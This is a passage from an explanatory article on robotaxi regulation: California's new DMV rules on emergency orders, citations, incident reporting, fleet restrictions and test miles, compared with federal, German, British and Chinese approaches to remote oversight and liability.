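The telephone rule should be easy to meet. During the San Francisco power cut, the city's calls to Waymo totalled about two and a half hours over a five-hour period, so a few dedicated staff could have answered nearly every call immediately. Freeing the cars is harder, and the rules set no deadline for it.

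When emergency officials order a company's cars out of an area, the company has two minutes to pass the instruction on to its fleet. A car averaging 15 mph covers half a mile in that time, so some cars may enter the area before they receive the instruction. An earlier draft of the rule banned driverless operation in the area until officials reopened it. After companies complained that this went beyond the state law the rule is based on, the DMV required them only to direct their fleets.

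In September 2025, a driverless car made an illegal U-turn in front of police officers in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, but they couldn't issue a ticket because nobody was driving (Rodriguez, 2026, *Driverless cars can now get citations*). Officers can now issue the company a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" for a traffic violation. The company must pass the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it as urgent.

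News reports called these notices tickets, but they carry no fine or points. After a traffic stop, the officer only has to leave the notice in the car, so the DMV depends on the company to hand it over. Koopman told Rodriguez that a fine of a few hundred dollars would mean little to a big company, and that what matters is what happens afterwards. According to the Assembly paper, it is unclear what the DMV would do with a notice. A human driver who collects enough violations loses their licence, but the rules set no equivalent number for a fleet.

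### What companies now report

The DMV dropped disengagement reports because they mixed real failures with precautionary takeovers and, it concluded, gave no meaningful insight into safety. Companies, which had argued for the change, now report immobilisations, system failures, miles driven and, for test cars, hard braking. These duties began 120 days after the rules took effect, or late August 2026 if the count starts on 28 April.

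An immobilisation report gives the location to within about 11 metres, how long the car stood there, what the company tried and who moved it.

The definitions leave gaps. A stall counts as involving several cars only if they were within 50 metres of each other, so a blackout that strands 40 cars at 40 different junctions might count as 40 separate incidents. The form also lists "moved by command issued by the remote assistant" as a way to clear a car, although the definition of an immobilisation covers only cars that someone retrieves or drives away. Two companies could interpret this differently and report very different totals.

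A bigger weakness of the system failure reports is that they may leave out the mistakes that matter most once the safety driver has gone. A company must report each time a test driver took over because a malfunction stopped the automated driving system from driving reliably, even if a simulation suggests that no crash would have followed. But if a test car drives smoothly towards a coned-off lane and the safety driver takes the wheel, the company could argue that nothing malfunctioned, because every component was working and the software's confidence was high. Under the old rules, the takeover counted if safety required it, though that measure was noisier.

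### Limiting a fleet without closing it

Until April the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit, so in August 2023 it had to rely on Cruise to halve its fleet voluntarily. Now it can order a smaller fleet, a smaller area or shorter hours, or require a person on board. It can do so immediately if it finds an "imminent hazard", which means severe injury is substantially likely before an investigation could finish.

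The DMV used this power in November when it banned Waymo from freeways. It could perhaps have gone much further, because the rules also let it immediately suspend cars under an open federal recall of their automated driving system. Waymo's closed-lane recall would probably qualify.

Restrictions are easier to impose than suspensions because they are milder. In the eight years before the new rules, the DMV acted against only two companies, Pony.ai and Cruise. The risk is that officials will impose a restriction when a suspension is justified. Restricting where the cars can drive suits Waymo's freeway fault, since it removes them from the roads where they failed. It would be a poor remedy for a fault that could appear on any street, as with the school buses. Shorter operating hours might still have helped in that case, and the DMV could now impose them.

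A company can get a restriction lifted by sending data that convinces the DMV it has dealt with the problem. The DMV can also act if a company gives it misleading information, as Cruise did by leaving out that its car had dragged a pedestrian.

### Test miles for each permit

Companies must now move through the permits in order:

| Vehicle | Miles with a safety driver before driverless testing | Driverless miles before commercial driverless service | Miles before widening a permit |
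| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary car | 50,000 | 50,000 | 25,000 |
| Low-speed vehicle (up to 25 mph) | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Vehicle over 10,000 lb | 500,000 | 500,000 | 250,000 |

Heavy vehicles can cover up to 80% of their miles in other states. Widening a permit includes adding new areas, road types or hours, or raising the top speed by more than 15 mph.

Twenty cars driving 100 miles a day would finish 50,000 miles in 25 days, so the mileage requirements will delay few serious companies. The safety case is more demanding. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The DMV relaxed even this requirement by letting companies submit a description of the evidence instead of all of it, though it can ask for more and consult outside experts.

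### The federal position

In the United States, the federal government traditionally regulates vehicles and the states regulate drivers. Remote staff don't fit clearly into either category, and the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey found no federal standards for their work.

NHTSA's main tool is a 2021 order, amended in June 2025, that requires companies to report crashes. Because it is an agency order, NHTSA could withdraw it. California requires companies to keep sending the state the same reports even if the federal order ends.

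Federal vehicle standards were written for vehicles with human drivers, so a robotaxi without a steering wheel or pedals needs an exemption from some of them. In August 2025 NHTSA granted Zoox an exemption for research and demonstration. The usual exemption for commercial vehicles covers at most 2,500 vehicles a year from each manufacturer. These exemptions concern the vehicle's equipment and don't set standards for the people who assist it.

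On 31 March 2026 Senator Edward J. Markey wrote to NHTSA that the industry was "deeply opaque about its reliance on human operators" and asked for an investigation. According to his office, a bill he promised would set standards for where remote staff work, what qualifications they need and how much delay is allowed.

The main industry bill in Congress in 2026 was the SELF DRIVE Act, which a House subcommittee advanced in February. It would require a safety case and raise the exemption limit to 90,000 vehicles a year. It would also restrict the states' power to make their own rules, and how much of California's system would survive depends on the final wording. The bill lapses if Congress doesn't pass it by early January 2027.

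### Germany, Britain and China

Germany changed its Road Traffic Act in 2021 to allow driverless vehicles in approved operating areas. Each vehicle must have a technical supervisor, a natural person who can switch off the automated driving and approve manoeuvres. The supervisor doesn't have to watch continuously. If the car could continue only by breaking a traffic rule, it must stop, propose a manoeuvre and send the supervisor the data needed to judge it. The car must refuse a manoeuvre that would endanger people. A 2022 regulation requires the supervisor to have an engineering or technical qualification, which is far more than California requires of a remote assistant.

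Germany has separate rules for remote driving. A five-year trial has allowed it since December 2025, and the person steering remotely has a driver's duties.

The German procedure is stricter than Waymo's in one useful way, because the car must get a person's approval for a specific breach of the rules. On East Oltorf Street in Austin, the Waymo agent only had to say whether the school bus had its signals on. After the agent wrongly answered "No", the software no longer detected that it was breaking a rule. A German car could make the same mistake if it sent a person the same question.

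Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 divides duties between two roles, and one company can hold both. An authorised self-driving entity, usually the developer, is responsible for how the car drives. On a trip with no responsible person on board, a licensed operator must oversee the vehicle and deal with problems such as breakdowns. Regulators can fine either one or withdraw its authority, and hiding safety information from them can be a crime. As of June 2025, the government planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027, with pilot services from spring 2026.

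China's transport ministry issued trial guidance in December 2023 that requires a safety officer on board taxis with less than full automation. Fully automated taxis may use remote safety officers instead, in designated areas and with the city's agreement, but there must be at least one officer for every three cars. This is still close to supervision, because one person with three video feeds can roughly follow what each car is doing.

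Operators have moved well beyond the ministry's ratio of one person to three cars. Pony.ai told investors in 2025 that it aimed to have one remote assistant for every 30 cars by the end of the year. A fleet of 1,000 cars would need 334 people on duty at the ministry's ratio and 34 at Pony.ai's. The company may be counting a different job from the ministry's safety officer, but a person covering 30 cars can only answer requests. Pony.ai would still have had more remote staff per car than Waymo, which has one assistant for every 43 cars.

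### Who answers for a remote worker's mistake

Suppose the car on East Oltorf Street had hit a child after the agent's wrong answer. The software moved the car, but it relied on the agent, who worked for one of Waymo's contractors.

| Place | Who answers to the regulator | Who pays the injured person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California | The permit holder | Whoever a court finds liable under ordinary injury and product law |
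| Germany | The vehicle's keeper and the technical supervisor, for their own duties | The keeper, without proof of fault, up to €10 million for injuries |
| Britain | The licensed operator for oversight, the self-driving entity for the driving | The vehicle's insurer, which can then recover the money from whoever was at fault |
| Shenzhen, China | The vehicle's owner or manager | The owner or manager, who can then claim against the maker for a defect |

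In California, the DMV can act against a company's permit for anything its employees, contractors or agents do, so Waymo couldn't avoid this by blaming a vendor in Michigan or Manila. That rule doesn't determine who pays damages. Employers must usually pay for their employees' mistakes, but American courts are less willing to make a company pay for an independent contractor's. Waymo would probably still face a claim, since it designed the question the remote worker answered and the software that relied on the answer. Test permit holders must show they can pay $5 million in damages.

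German law protects crash victims best. The vehicle's keeper pays whether the error was the software's or the remote supervisor's, and must also insure the supervisor. The result is similar in Britain, where the insurer pays. In both countries, companies that have the records argue over the cause afterwards.

Individual workers may still bear some of the blame. After the fatal Uber crash in Tempe, prosecutors charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, but not the company, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. A remote assistant has less control than a safety driver, sees only what the car sends, and may answer questions from many cars in an hour. Blaming the assistant for wrongly answering "No" would do little to improve the system that acted on the answer.

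### Whether request rates should be public

California's rules and the German, British and Chinese rules discussed here do not require companies to publish how often their cars request help. The companies' refusal to give Markey this information was therefore lawful, and the question is whether the law should change.

The industry's best argument against publishing how often cars request remote help is that outsiders would rank companies by those rates, as they did with the disengagement reports, and so reward companies whose cars request help less often in uncertain situations.

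Companies can also argue that the regulator, not the public, needs the number. The DMV can ask for it and says exemptions in the state's public records law protect confidential business information. The DMV's outside experts must sign confidentiality agreements.

But confidential figures don't help a city's emergency managers, who have to plan for the next blackout without knowing how many requests it would produce. The commercial objection is also weaker against a law than against a senator's letter, because a company that discloses alone helps its rivals, while a law makes every company disclose at once. Waymo's long stops are already public in California, and the company has kept growing there.

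A law could keep companies from being ranked by how often their cars request help by making them publish only their longest waits for an answer and the share of answers that reviewers find wrong. Rivals would learn little about a company's software from those two figures, and the company could improve them only by hiring enough people and training them well, or by having its cars ask clearer questions.
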